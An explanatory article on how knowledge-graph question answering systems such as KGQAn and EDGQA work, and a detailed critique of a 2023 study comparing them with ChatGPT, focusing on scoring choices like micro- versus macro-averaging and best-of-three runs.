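# ChatGPT compared with question answering systems over knowledge graphs

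## Knowledge graphs, the systems that query them, and ChatGPT in early 2023

A knowledge graph is a database of linked facts. A graph question answering (QA) system turns a question in ordinary language into a formal query, runs it on the graph and returns the result. *No One is Perfect* (2018), a study of the components of these systems, counted more than 62 systems that had appeared since 2010. At the end of November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answered many of the same questions without querying a database. The first comparison of the two, *ChatGPT versus Traditional Question Answering for Knowledge Graphs*, by Omar, Mangukiya and colleagues, came out in February 2023, and a larger test followed in March.

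### Facts as triples

A knowledge graph is a collection of facts, each in the form of a triple: a subject, a relation and an object. The subject is an entity, meaning a thing with its own identifier in the database, such as a person, a sea or a scientific paper. The object is either another entity or a plain value such as a date. Wikidata, the Wikimedia Foundation's companion to Wikipedia, is a well-known example. DBpedia and YAGO also cover general knowledge, while DBLP and the Microsoft Academic Graph cover publications and their authors. The word "graph" comes from drawing the entities as dots and the relations as arrows between them. A tiny one might hold five triples:

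| Subject | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|
| Baltic Sea | outflow | Danish straits |
| Baltic Sea | nearest city | Kaliningrad |
| Baltic Sea | type | Sea |
| Vistula Lagoon | nearest city | Kaliningrad |
| Vistula Lagoon | type | Lagoon |

The first two rows mirror facts in DBpedia; the others are there to make the example work.

The running example in Omar, Dhall and colleagues' *A Universal Question-Answering Platform for Knowledge Graphs* (2023) is a question about this corner of the map. It asks for the sea into which the Danish Straits flow and on whose shore Kaliningrad lies. In SPARQL, the standard language for querying knowledge graphs, and with the long identifiers cut down to readable names, the question becomes:

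```
SELECT ?sea WHERE {
  ?sea  outflow      Danish_straits .
  ?sea  nearestCity  Kaliningrad .
}
```

Anything that starts with a question mark is a variable. The database engine searches for every entity that makes both lines true when it replaces `?sea`. The Baltic Sea satisfies both lines but the Vistula Lagoon satisfies only the second, so the query returns only the Baltic Sea. Many knowledge graphs, including DBpedia, Wikidata and YAGO, accept such queries at a web address called an endpoint.

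The hard part is knowing the names DBpedia uses. Hardly anyone who has not studied DBpedia would guess that its relation for "city on the shore" is `nearestCity`. The other relation is even harder to guess because its direction is reversed. The question says the straits flow into the sea, but DBpedia lists the straits as the sea's outflow. This mismatch may arise because the question comes from LC-QuAD 1.0, a test set whose makers generated the questions from templates. A real query also needs the full identifier of every entity and relation, and a query with a slightly wrong identifier usually returns nothing.

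Many questions also take several steps to answer. *Search-on-Graph-R1* (2026) formally defines a graph as a set of triples (e, r, e′) and the task as finding the subset of its entities that answers a question q. That subset is typically several relations away from the entities in the question. For example, finding the capital of the country that Kaliningrad belongs to takes two hops, from city to country and then from country to capital.

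### How EDGQA turns a question into a query

Graph QA systems commonly split the work into question understanding, linking, and execution with filtering. Question understanding identifies the entities, relations, and unknown in the question and arranges them in a small abstract graph. For the Baltic question, it should produce two patterns, (unknown, flows, Danish Straits) and (unknown, city on the shore, Kaliningrad). Linking matches those phrases to the entities and relations of a particular knowledge graph, so that "city on the shore" becomes `nearestCity`. Execution builds and runs the SPARQL query, and filtering removes answers of the wrong kind.

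Hu, Shu and colleagues presented EDGQA in *EDG-Based Question Decomposition for Complex Question Answering over Knowledge Bases* (2021). The system uses a standard parser to turn a question into a constituency tree, in which words group into phrases and phrases into larger phrases. Hand-written rules then take the tree apart and rebuild it as an "entity description graph", made up of entities and the descriptions attached to them. The researchers tailored the rules to LC-QuAD 1.0 and to QALD-9, a smaller and harder test set of questions written by people.

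EDGQA's rules fail immediately on the Baltic question. According to the system's log, which Omar, Dhall and colleagues cite, it labelled "Danish Straits" as a relation and "flow" as an entity, and produced the pattern (unknown, Danish Straits, flow). Better linking cannot repair this. In *Question Decomposition Tree for Answering Complex Questions over Knowledge Bases*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) write that the rules cover a limited range of questions and depend heavily on the parser, and that early mistakes carry into later steps because each step processes its own piece without considering the whole sentence. Entity description graphs also cannot represent a question whose answer is not an entity, such as a yes-or-no question. Huang and two co-authors had worked on EDGQA, so they knew the system well, though they were also promoting a replacement. On questions whose structure graduate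 students had annotated, EDGQA's rules got the depth of nesting right 73% of the time, against 96.5% for the new trained model.

For linking, EDGQA combines the results of three existing tools, Falcon, EARL and Dexter, which look up phrases in indexes that must be built beforehand from the target graph. It links entities first, uses them to narrow the possible relations, and then ranks the rest with BERT, a small language model. Building the indexes is slow. Falcon alone took 6.5 hours to index a copy of DBpedia with 194 million triples, and 103 hours to index the Microsoft Academic Graph, which has about 13 billion. Falcon also relies on each entity having its name in a standard field. If a graph stores names elsewhere, an engineer has to choose the right field by hand for each type of entity.

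Filtering also depends on preparation. EDGQA collects all the entity types in the graph in advance, then adds a line to the query that restricts the answer's type. In this example, the line requires `?sea` to have the type Sea, so the database doesn't return lagoons.

### How KGQAn does it without preparation

Omar, Dhall and colleagues built KGQAn to avoid all this work on each new graph. It treats question understanding as text generation. The team fine-tuned BART, a language model that learns to turn one text into another, by training it further on 1,752 questions that they had annotated by hand with the right triple patterns. Given the Baltic question, the model correctly writes out the two patterns in the question's own words, without DBpedia names. KGQAn has not yet consulted any graph, so the patterns have no direction. This helps with the Baltic question, which has the water flowing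 the wrong way.

A second, much smaller neural network predicts whether the answer should be a date, a number, a yes or no, or a string of text. If it is a string, KGQAn takes the first noun in the question as the expected type, here "sea". This method is crude, but its mistakes affect only the final filter. KGQAn is limited more by its assumption that each question has one main unknown, which left the 2023 version unable to represent a question about both when and where something began.

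Linking happens while the user waits. For "Kaliningrad", KGQAn sends the endpoint a query for entities with that word anywhere in their attached text. Common database engines for knowledge graphs build a full-text index by default, so nobody has to prepare one. At most 400 candidates come back, and KGQAn scores each against the phrase. It represents every word as a vector, such that words with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions, and averages the similarity over all pairs of words:

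S(X, Y) = Σ sim(xᵢ, yⱼ) / (|X| · |Y|)

In this formula, X and Y are the two lists of word vectors, |X| and |Y| are their lengths, and sim is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. DBpedia's entry for Kaliningrad scores 1.00, and the entry "Yantar, Kaliningrad" scores 0.83. The team kept only the best match for each entity in their experiments.

KGQAn then fetches every relation attached to the linked entities, in both directions, and ranks them by the same formula. The top five for "city on the shore" are `city`, `locationCity`, `nearestCity`, `cities` and `country`. The right one is third, so a system that used only the top match would fail. KGQAn keeps up to 20 relations per phrase, builds a query from each valid combination, and runs the 40 that score best. These queries can return wrong answers along with right ones, so each query also fetches the type of whatever it finds, and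 KGQAn drops the answers whose type does not fit the prediction. For the Baltic question it returns the Baltic Sea. If the question had mentioned only Kaliningrad, a query on the toy graph above would also have returned the lagoon, and the filter would have removed it.

KGQAn searches all the text attached to an entity, which helps on graphs with opaque identifiers. In the Microsoft Academic Graph, for example, the computer scientist Jim Gray is identified by the number 2279569217, and his name is stored in a separate triple. KGQAn can find him by name, which is impossible with an index built only from identifiers. To use KGQAn on another graph, a user supplies the address of that graph's endpoint.

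### ChatGPT in early 2023

ChatGPT had none of these parts. OpenAI (2022) described it at launch as a fine-tuned version of a GPT-3.5 model that had finished training early that year. OpenAI fine-tuned it with example conversations written by human trainers and the trainers' rankings of alternative replies. AIwire (2022) reported that the GPT-3.5 models had learned from text and code dating from before the fourth quarter of 2021. OpenAI added web search later, but at the time its help page warned users that the chatbot had no internet connection and limited knowledge of events after 2021.

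ChatGPT therefore generated its reply word by word from what its parameters had retained from training, without consulting any source. For the Baltic question, it needed no index and no mapping from "shore" to `nearestCity`, and it could not fail by building the wrong parse tree. But it also produced no query that anyone could inspect afterwards. OpenAI cautioned that ChatGPT "sometimes writes plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers", and that repeating a prompt or rewording it slightly could change the result.

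Graph QA systems often fail by returning nothing. Omar, Mangukiya and colleagues point out that the user then cannot tell whether the graph lacks the fact or the software failed at some step. Successful answers also differ in form. When asked who founded Intel, a graph QA system returns a list of entities, while ChatGPT wrote a paragraph that included the founders' names.

People had reason to wonder whether ChatGPT made the dedicated systems unnecessary, since both let users get facts by asking in plain language. The dedicated systems had taken years of work on rules, annotations and indexes, and one of the best still mistook the name of a strait for a relation. ChatGPT coped with free phrasing, required no setup and explained its answers. If it could also supply the facts, there would be little need for the older systems.

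It was doubtful that ChatGPT had the facts it needed. Omar, Mangukiya and colleagues cite a rate of about two Wikipedia edits a second, and Wikidata receives hundreds of thousands of edits a day, but a model's knowledge doesn't change until it is retrained. Companies also keep their own graphs, and a chatbot is unlikely to have been trained on their private data. *A Survey of Task-Oriented Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (2025) lists customer-service bots among the practical uses of graph question answering, which businesses value for its precise answers. Omar, Mangukiya and colleagues were more interested in a chatbot that would converse like ChatGPT and fetch its facts from a graph than in replacing one system with the other.

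### Scoring a single answer

Researchers can compare such different systems using a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with gold answers (the answers that count as correct). For graph benchmarks, the gold answers usually come from a SPARQL query that the makers attach to each question and run on one particular copy of the graph, so answers are judged against that copy. The DBpedia copies behind LC-QuAD 1.0 and QALD-9 date from 2016.

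The simplest score is exact match, which accepts an answer only if it equals a gold answer after ignoring small differences such as capitals and a leading "the". If the gold answer is "Baltic Sea", then "the Baltic sea" scores 1, but "It is the Baltic, which borders Sweden and Poland" scores 0, although it is also correct.

Questions with several answers need finer measures. Precision is the share of the given answers that are correct, and recall is the share of the gold answers that the system gave. F1 combines them as their harmonic mean:

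F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the question is which countries have a coast on the Baltic Sea, and the gold list has nine: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Russia and Sweden. Three invented replies would score as follows.

| Reply | Answers given | Correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden and Poland only | 2 | 2 | 100% | 22% | 36% |
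| Five of the nine, plus Norway | 6 | 5 | 83% | 56% | 67% |
| All nine, plus nine wrong countries | 18 | 9 | 50% | 100% | 67% |

The reply in the top row ("countries such as Sweden and Poland") is something a person might well say in conversation, and it contains no error, but it gets the lowest F1 of the three. The other two replies have the same F1, though few people would find them equally useful. Under an exact-match rule that accepts any one gold answer, "Sweden" alone would get full marks, while its F1 is only 20%.

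A score for a whole benchmark also depends on how the questions are combined, and pooling all the answers into a micro-average gives the most weight to questions with long lists of answers. In a reproducibility check for the SIGMOD database conference, Li, Shahbazi and colleagues, a team that included KGQAn's first author, measured how KGQAn's filter affects precision and recall across a whole benchmark. Turning the filter on raised precision on QALD-9 from 29.0% to 51.1% because it removed many wrong answers. Recall fell from 41.1% to 38.7% because the filter also removed a few right ones, and F1 rose from 34.0% to 44.1%. On LC-QuAD 1.0, F1 rose only from 49.0% to 51.7%.

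## How the first comparison was run, February 2023

Omar, Mangukiya and colleagues put the same 450 questions to two graph QA systems, KGQAn and EDGQA, and to two language models, ChatGPT and Galactica. Galactica was Meta's model for scientific work, trained on research papers, filtered web pages and Wikipedia, which made it a natural candidate for questions about publications. The team used the "standard" model, one of five sizes, with 6.7 billion parameters. Because the graph systems returned database entries and the language models returned prose, the team had to decide how to score both on the same scale, and most of those decisions helped one side or the other.

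### Where the questions came from

The QALD-9 test set for DBpedia supplied 150 of the questions, and benchmarks for YAGO, DBLP and the Microsoft Academic Graph (MAG) supplied 100 each. Those three graphs had no standard test, so Omar, Dhall and colleagues had made the benchmarks for their paper on KGQAn. They asked students with a background in computer science to write questions similar to the QALD-9 questions that most QA systems could already solve. They then annotated each question with a correct SPARQL query and the answers it returned. The YAGO questions ask about people and places, and the other two sets ask about papers, authors and citations.

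That brief suited graph QA systems and produced simpler questions than QALD-9's. The team classified 247 of the 300 student questions (82%) as single-fact questions, compared with 81 of the 150 in QALD-9 (54%). All 450 are of kinds KGQAn could represent: one fact, one fact with the type of answer named in the question, several facts, or a yes-or-no statement. KGQAn could not handle questions with two unknowns, requests for a count, or questions tied to a date. ChatGPT could attempt all of these, but the team tried them only in a side test, with ten questions of each kind from another benchmark, LC-QuAD 2.0.

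Three of the four authors (Omar, Kalnis and Mansour) had built KGQAn, one of the systems compared, and three of the four benchmarks were also their own. EDGQA was at a disadvantage. Its makers had implemented it for DBpedia, according to the *EDGQA* project page, and tested it on LC-QuAD 1.0 and QALD-9, so it was not designed for YAGO, DBLP or MAG. Omar, Dhall and colleagues adapted it by building the Falcon indexes and choosing the name fields for MAG by hand. For EDGQA's other two linking tools they mention only the ready-made DBpedia indexes, so EDGQA apparently used only Falcon for linking on the new graphs.

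ChatGPT may have had an advantage on the QALD-9 questions because its training text, which ran to 2021, could have contained the test file, including the gold answers. NLIWoD, the workshop that hosted the QALD-9 challenge in 2018, linked to the file on the public code site GitHub. The students' questions were too new to have been in the training text.

### The seven criteria

The team judged the systems on seven criteria.

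| Criterion | What it asks | How the team assessed it |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Do the answers match the gold answers? | Precision, recall and micro-F1 on all 450 questions |
| Determinism | Does the same question get the same answer again? | Three runs of each question |
| Robustness | Can the system cope with spelling and grammar mistakes? | Five questions that ChatGPT could answer, each in five faulty versions |
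| Explainability | Does the answer come with reasons or useful detail? | Reading the language models' replies |
| Question understanding | Did the system grasp the question, even if its answer was wrong? | Reading the first-stage output of the graph QA systems and the replies of the language models |
| Recent information | Do the answers keep up with changes in the facts? | Reasoning from how each system works |
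| Generality | Does the system work on graphs from different fields without retraining? | Comparing correctness across the four graphs |

Omar, Mangukiya and colleagues describe these seven metrics as "for quantitative assessment", but they report whole-benchmark figures only for correctness and determinism, and they reuse the correctness figures for generality. They judged the rest themselves, and the paper's closing table sums up those judgements in words such as "low", "advanced" and "Yes".

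The list mixes the strengths of both kinds of system. Chatbots do well on robustness, explanation and free phrasing almost automatically because of how they are built, while KGQAn's designers set out to achieve generality and provide recent information. The 450 questions could not have tested recency, because every gold answer came from a frozen copy of a graph. A model whose knowledge stopped in 2021 was, if anything, more up to date than a copy of DBpedia from 2016.

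### Three ways of prompting ChatGPT

The team ran ChatGPT in three modes. In the default mode, they typed each question unchanged and used the "regenerate response" button to get three replies, because its answers varied between attempts.

ChatGPT tended to give incomplete lists. When asked for all of an actor's films, for example, it would name only a few. In the follow-up mode, the team typed "continue" after the first reply to get a fuller list.

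The Excel mode was meant to fix the same fault and also remove the chatbot's prose. Each conversation began with a message telling ChatGPT to answer only with a spreadsheet-style table, with numbered rows and no explanations. The team then put "List out all" in front of every question. Because the mode changed the format and also explicitly asked for complete answers, a better score would not show which change caused the improvement. The mode also removed the explanations that earned ChatGPT credit under another criterion.

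KGQAn and EDGQA had no equivalent of this follow-up prompting, because a SPARQL query returns everything that matches it and asking again would have changed nothing. The extra modes therefore favour ChatGPT relative to what a casual user would have seen, though any user could have typed "continue". The paper reports the three modes separately, so readers can see how much each one added. The default mode is closest to ordinary use in early 2023.

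### Scoring prose by hand

A script from the QALD challenge scored the graph QA systems. For ChatGPT and Galactica, people read the replies, looked for the expected answers, and compared them with the names that the graph gives its entities. This is easy for a list of films but takes judgement for a paragraph on the founding of Intel, because the scorer has to decide which of the names mentioned count as answers. A reply might mention Andy Grove, who joined Intel at the start but did not found it, and a careful scorer would not count him as a wrong answer.

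Hand scoring spared ChatGPT penalties that software would have applied. *Benchmarking Question Answering Systems* (Usbeck, Röder and colleagues, 2016) describes a public platform for scoring graph QA systems that can also accept a plain name as an answer. The platform looked up every entity with that name, so a name shared by several entities could lower a system's precision even when the answer was right. It also compared dates and numbers character by character.

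Scoring the replies by hand also left room for error and for bias in either direction. The scorers knew whose answers they were reading, and some of them had presumably worked on KGQAn. Omar, Mangukiya and colleagues do not say how many people scored the replies or how often two scorers agreed, but they published the raw results, so others could check the judgements. The figures for KGQAn are better supported, because Li and colleagues ran the team's scripts on other machines in the reproducibility check and got the same answer-quality scores.

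ChatGPT's training data covered events up to 2021, five years past the end of the DBpedia copy, so naming a film from 2018 would have lowered its precision. The team therefore left out of the scoring any answer that the graph did not contain. Read literally, this rule would also have removed invented names and hidden a typical fault of chatbots. The scorers cannot have applied it that strictly, since ChatGPT's default precision on QALD-9 was only 56%.

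The rule protects precision but not recall. If a question asks for the mayor of a town that elected a new one in 2019 and ChatGPT names the new mayor, the scorers set the answer aside but still count the old mayor as a gold answer that ChatGPT missed. The rule also did not help when the graph was newer than the model. The DBLP copy dates from June 2022, so it held some months of publications that ChatGPT could not have seen. This put ChatGPT at a disadvantage, though probably a small one.

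Benchmark results depend on which copy of the graph is used. Usbeck and colleagues warn that running the queries of an old QALD benchmark on a later DBpedia gives results completely different from the gold answers, and that some queries do not run at all. For QALD-9, the instructions in KGQAn's code repository, CoDS-GCS's *KGQAn*, are to load the April 2016 copy of DBpedia, but the KGQAn paper appears to list the October one.

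### The best of three runs

For each question, the team computed correctness from the best of ChatGPT's three replies. They classified every reply as correct, wrong or no answer, and published the pattern of the three runs for QALD-9 and MAG, so readers can work out what other scoring rules would have given.

| Rule for counting a question as correct | QALD-9 (150 questions) | MAG (100 questions) |
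|---|---|---|
| The first reply is correct | 88 | 16 |
| At least two of the three replies are correct | 106 | 17 |
| Any of the three replies is correct | 117 | 20 |

On QALD-9, the rule raises ChatGPT's score from 59% of the questions to 78%. It is the most generous of the three rules, and it picks the best reply using the gold answers, which no real user has. It doesn't change KGQAn's score, because KGQAn builds the same query and returns the same answers every time.

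ChatGPT's first replies were also oddly weak. Between the first and second runs on QALD-9, 25 questions went from a failure to a correct answer and only 4 went the other way. If the replies had varied purely by chance, the two numbers would have been about equal. In 22 of the 25 cases, ChatGPT had at first given no useful answer. The team does not explain why the first replies were worse, but a single run would have understated what ChatGPT could do. It was therefore reasonable to allow for repeated attempts, even if taking the best of three was too generous.

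The determinism figures, 68% for QALD-9 and 91% for MAG, come from the same patterns. They are the shares of questions on which all three replies got the same grade, so three different wrong answers would count as consistent. On MAG, most of the consistent results were failures. ChatGPT gave no answer three times on 53 questions, a wrong answer three times on 23, and a right answer three times on only 15.

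### Micro-averages and macro-averages

The main score for correctness was the micro-F1, which pools the answers to all the questions before computing anything. For question i, let Gᵢ be the set of gold answers, Sᵢ the set of answers the system gave, and Cᵢ the answers that appear in both. With each sum running over all the questions:

micro-precision = Σ|Cᵢ| / Σ|Sᵢ|

micro-recall = Σ|Cᵢ| / Σ|Gᵢ|

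micro-F1 = 2 × micro-precision × micro-recall / (micro-precision + micro-recall)

A macro-average is the mean of the scores for each question. Two of the study's example questions show how far apart the results can be. Suppose ChatGPT names both of Intel's two founders. Suppose also that the gold list of Tom Cruise's films has 40 titles, and ChatGPT gives four of them and no wrong ones.

| | Gold answers | Given | Correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
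|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who founded Intel? | 2 | 2 | 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All films with Tom Cruise | 40 | 4 | 4 | 100% | 10% | 18% |
| Micro-average | 42 | 6 | 6 | 100% | 14% | 25% |
| Macro-average | | | | 100% | 55% | 59% |

ChatGPT made no false statements and answered one question perfectly, yet its micro-F1 is 25%. The films account for 40 of the 42 gold answers, so they almost entirely determine the score. If ChatGPT had failed the Intel question completely, its micro-F1 would have dropped only to 17%, while its macro-F1 would have fallen from 59% to 9%. If typing "continue" had produced 16 more correct titles, its micro-F1 would have risen to 69%. Micro-averaging therefore favors systems that return complete lists, as a database query does, over systems that give examples.

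There is a case for micro-recall, because someone who wants a full list to feed into another program has little use for four films out of 40. The team had such users in mind. But a few questions with very long answer lists can dominate the score. ChatGPT's default micro-recall on MAG was 0.04%, even though it got 15 questions right in every run, so the 100 questions must have had more than 30,000 gold answers in total. Most of those questions depend on a single fact, so a few must have had thousands of answers each.

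There is also good reason to think the four systems' scores were not all the same kind of average. Omar, Mangukiya and colleagues describe every score as a micro-average, but their figures for EDGQA match those in the earlier KGQAn paper exactly, and their figures for KGQAn match almost exactly. In that paper, Omar, Dhall and colleagues called the scores "Macro F1".

The reported scores also suggest macro-averaging. EDGQA's precision and recall on MAG are both 4.00%, which is the macro-average if it got four of the 100 questions fully right and nothing else. In a micro-average, equal precision and recall would mean that EDGQA returned as many answers as there were gold answers, which is over 30,000. On QALD-9, EDGQA's precision of 31.3% and recall of 40.3% would give a micro-F1 of 35.2%, their harmonic mean. The study reports 32.0%, which is possible if it averaged the F1 scores of separate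 questions, because that average need not equal the harmonic mean of the overall precision and recall.

The evidence for KGQAn is less direct and comes from gAnswer, an older graph QA system that appears beside it in the earlier paper. gAnswer answered two of the 100 DBLP questions and scored exactly 2.00% for recall, as a macro-average would give. Its precision was 78.00%, which blank replies could explain. *evaluation.py*, the official scoring script for questions on an older graph called Freebase, gives an empty answer a recall of zero and a precision of one. If the QALD script follows the same convention, two correct answers and 76 blanks make 78%. The paper's F1 for gAnswer is then the harmonic mean of the two averages. This variant of the macro score is even more lenient, and would have given ChatGPT 71% in the example with Intel and Tom Cruise.

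The study very probably compared macro-averages for the graph QA systems with micro-averages for the language models, which put ChatGPT at a serious disadvantage wherever the answer lists were long. Using the same average for all systems would not have changed the order on MAG, because ChatGPT got at most 20 of those questions right, too few to overtake KGQAn under any of these averages. On QALD-9, where ChatGPT got up to 117 of 150 right, the published F1 scores do not reliably show which system answered more questions well.

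## What the first comparison found on correctness

KGQAn had a higher F1 than ChatGPT on three of the four benchmarks, with a very large gap on the two academic graphs. ChatGPT had the higher F1 on YAGO. In their closing table, Omar, Mangukiya and colleagues rated ChatGPT's correctness "low" and KGQAn's "high". They also counted how many questions each system answered, and ChatGPT answered many more than KGQAn on QALD-9, the best-known of the four question sets.

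### The published scores

All figures are percentages.

| Benchmark and measure | KGQAn | EDGQA | Galactica | ChatGPT, default | ChatGPT, Excel | ChatGPT, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QALD-9, precision | 49.81 | 31.30 | 14.19 | 55.85 | 52.08 | 60.94 |
| QALD-9, recall | 39.39 | 40.30 | 2.31 | 10.61 | 13.65 | 14.44 |
| QALD-9, F1 | 43.99 | 32.00 | 3.97 | 17.83 | 21.63 | 23.34 |
| YAGO, precision | 48.48 | 41.90 | 9.92 | 76.10 | 79.95 | 87.185 |
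| YAGO, recall | 65.22 | 40.80 | 3.48 | 36.30 | 43.25 | 52.29 |
| YAGO, F1 | 55.62 | 41.40 | 5.15 | 49.15 | 56.14 | 65.56 |
| DBLP, precision | 57.86 | 8.00 | 1.50 | 48.28 | 45.76 | 51.52 |
| DBLP, recall | 52.02 | 8.00 | 0.42 | 0.74 | 2.85 | 3.59 |
| DBLP, F1 | 54.78 | 8.00 | 0.66 | 1.46 | 5.37 | 6.72 |
| MAG, precision | 55.41 | 4.00 | 18.02 | 28.13 | 32.67 | 33.14 |
| MAG, recall | 45.61 | 4.00 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
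| MAG, F1 | 50.04 | 4.00 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.11 |

The precision of 87.185 is probably a misprint for 87.85, since only the second number gives the published F1.

KGQAn's F1 stayed between 44 and 56 on all four graphs, while ChatGPT's ranged from 65.56 to almost zero. EDGQA, which was built for DBpedia, also did far worse on the academic graphs, but for a different reason. According to Omar, Dhall and colleagues, it could not identify long names such as paper titles. Galactica scored lowest on every graph, even though its training on research papers should have helped it answer questions about publications.

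Both special prompting modes raised ChatGPT's F1. Typing "continue" added 5.5 points on QALD-9, 16.4 on YAGO and 5.3 on DBLP, and the Excel mode added 3.8, 7.0 and 3.9 points on the same benchmarks. On YAGO, ChatGPT trailed KGQAn by 6 points in the default mode but led by half a point in the Excel mode and by 10 after a "continue". On MAG, its F1 did not exceed 0.16 in any mode.

The follow-up mode also raised precision on every benchmark, which is surprising because a chatbot pressed for more names might start guessing. Part of the increase probably comes from pooling answers across all the questions in a benchmark. If "continue" brings out 15 more correct film titles, they raise the precision of the whole benchmark by diluting wrong answers to unrelated questions.

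Counts for DBLP can be estimated by finding the smallest whole numbers that reproduce all the published percentages for the language models. On this estimate, there were about 1,890 gold answers in total, and ChatGPT gave 29 answers in the default mode (14 correct), 118 in the Excel mode (54 correct) and 132 in the follow-up mode (68 correct). The follow-up mode found almost five times as many correct answers as the default but still missed more than 96% of the gold answers. Galactica gave an estimated 530 answers, 8 of them correct.

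These counts are hard to reconcile with the team's remark that "ChatGPT does not add any irrelevant answers". In the default mode, about half of ChatGPT's answers on DBLP and 44% of those on QALD-9 were wrong. It was more precise than KGQAn on the two general benchmarks and less precise on the two academic ones.

### Counting questions instead of answers

The paper also reports how many questions KGQAn and ChatGPT answered correctly, with ChatGPT credited if any of its three runs succeeded. The counts for EDGQA are in the earlier KGQAn paper.

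| System | QALD-9 (150) | YAGO (100) | DBLP (100) | MAG (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGQAn | 62 | 68 | 54 | 53 |
| EDGQA | 61 | 43 | 8 | 4 |
| ChatGPT, follow-up | 117 | 59 | 13 | 20 |

By this count, ChatGPT answered nearly twice as many QALD-9 questions as KGQAn, although its F1 was about half as high. On YAGO, KGQAn answered nine more questions than ChatGPT but had a lower F1. ChatGPT answered more questions than EDGQA on every benchmark, yet EDGQA had the higher F1 on three of them. On MAG, for example, ChatGPT answered 20 questions and EDGQA answered 4, but EDGQA's F1 was 36 times ChatGPT's.

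For KGQAn, "answered correctly" is a generous measure, because a question counts if the system returned at least one right answer, however many wrong ones came with it. Omar, Dhall and colleagues had counted the questions on which KGQAn scored zero for both recall and F1, and there were 88 on QALD-9, 32 on YAGO, 46 on DBLP and 47 on MAG. The remaining questions number 62, 68, 54 and 53, which match the figures in the table.

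The team seems to have treated ChatGPT in the same way. On QALD-9 the default replies also answered 117 questions in at least one run, so the follow-up mode added no questions, yet recall rose from 10.6% to 14.4%. The extra answers must have gone into lists that already counted as correct. (On MAG the two totals match as well, at 20.)

Long lists of gold answers explain most of the disagreement on QALD-9. ChatGPT's default replies contained at least one right answer for each of 117 questions, but those answers made up only 10.6% of the pool of gold answers, so the pool must have held at least 1,100. If each of the 33 questions ChatGPT failed had a single gold answer, getting all 33 right would have raised its recall by at most 3 points. Its recall was low mainly because it left out most of the answers on the long lists, which a user who wanted one fact would not have noticed.

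On MAG the effect is extreme. The follow-up mode's precision of 33.14% requires at least 56 right answers out of 169, and with an F1 of 0.11%, that implies at least 97,000 gold answers for 100 questions. To match KGQAn's F1, ChatGPT would have had to write out more than 30,000 correct names without a mistake. No chatbot reply could have done that, so ChatGPT's micro-F1 on MAG was bound to be close to zero.

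KGQAn almost certainly did not return tens of thousands of answers, because its scores behave like macro-averages. Macro-averaged recall can't exceed the share of questions with at least one right answer, since each question adds at most its own share, but micro-averaged recall can. Here is KGQAn's recall beside its share of questions answered, with ChatGPT's follow-up mode for contrast.

| | QALD-9 | YAGO | DBLP | MAG |
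|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGQAn, questions answered | 41% | 68% | 54% | 53% |
| KGQAn, recall | 39% | 65% | 52% | 46% |
| ChatGPT, questions answered | 78% | 59% | 13% | 20% |
| ChatGPT, recall | 14% | 52% | 4% | 0.06% |

KGQAn's recall is always just under the ceiling, as are EDGQA's four recall figures. ChatGPT's recall does not vary consistently with the number of questions it answered. This difference supports the suspicion that the study compared macro-averages for the graph QA systems with micro-averages for the language models. The figures also suggest that KGQAn usually found either nearly all the answers to a question or none.

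EDGQA's F1 on QALD-9 is harder to explain. The published figure is 32.0, but the harmonic mean of the published precision and recall is 35.2. Averaging the F1 scores of individual questions would explain the difference, but on LC-QuAD 1.0 EDGQA's F1 of 53.1 is exactly the harmonic mean of its precision and recall, 50.5 and 56.0. Either the two benchmarks were scored differently or one of the figures is a misprint. The ranking on QALD-9 is the same either way, since both 32.0 and 35.2 lie between ChatGPT's best score and KGQAn's.

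The data allow part of a fair comparison on the general benchmarks, for recall. On YAGO, ChatGPT answered 59 of the 100 questions, so its macro-recall could not have been above 59%, while KGQAn's was 65%. KGQAn would therefore have led on recall, and any ChatGPT lead on F1 would have come from precision alone. On QALD-9, ChatGPT would have passed KGQAn's 39% if its replies to the 117 questions contained, on average, just over half of the gold answers. That would be so if 60 of those questions had only one gold answer each, which seems likely for a set full of questions about who, when and where. With only the first replies counted, the average would have had to be about two-thirds. The published F1 scores put KGQAn first on QALD-9 and ChatGPT first on YAGO. A like-for-like average could plausibly have put ChatGPT first on QALD-9 and narrowed or reversed its lead on YAGO.

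### What changed from run to run

Counting the best of three runs raised ChatGPT's score on QALD-9 but didn't change which system came out ahead. ChatGPT answered 83 questions correctly in all three runs, more than KGQAn's 62. On MAG, ChatGPT's most generous total was 20, far below KGQAn's 53. The run-by-run patterns are unpublished only for YAGO and DBLP, where KGQAn led even by the most generous count, so a stricter rule could only have widened its lead.

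The patterns show more than the totals do. Added up run by run, they give this:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QALD-9: correct | 88 | 109 | 109 |
| QALD-9: wrong | 19 | 35 | 36 |
| QALD-9: no answer | 43 | 6 | 5 |
| MAG: correct | 16 | 17 | 19 |
| MAG: wrong | 27 | 28 | 27 |
| MAG: no answer | 57 | 55 | 54 |

On QALD-9, ChatGPT at first gave no answer to 43 questions. On a second attempt, made with the "regenerate response" button, it got 22 of them right and 15 wrong, and again gave no answer to 6. It was right on 59% of the 37 questions it answered this time, compared with 82% of those it answered in the first run. Regenerating therefore added both correct answers and errors, and the best-of-three rule counted the added correct answers but not the added errors.

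This did not happen on MAG. In every run, ChatGPT gave no answer to more than half of the questions and answered about 27 wrongly, more than it got right. Asked how many papers a researcher named Du Linna had published, it suggested searching online or contacting the person's employer. That is more helpful than a made-up number to someone looking up a fact, but the two count almost the same in the correctness scores. Neither adds to recall, and a wrong answer also lowers precision slightly.

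The team's "determinism" percentage counts repeated failures as consistent, so ChatGPT scored highest on DBLP, at 94%, where it answered the fewest questions. On YAGO it scored 85%. A more useful figure is the share of questions ChatGPT got right every time, out of those it got right at least once. That was 71% on QALD-9 (83 of 117) and 75% on MAG (15 of 20), so by this measure it was about equally reliable on both. Its determinism score was higher on MAG (91%, against 68% on QALD-9) because it failed repeatedly on a larger share of the questions there.

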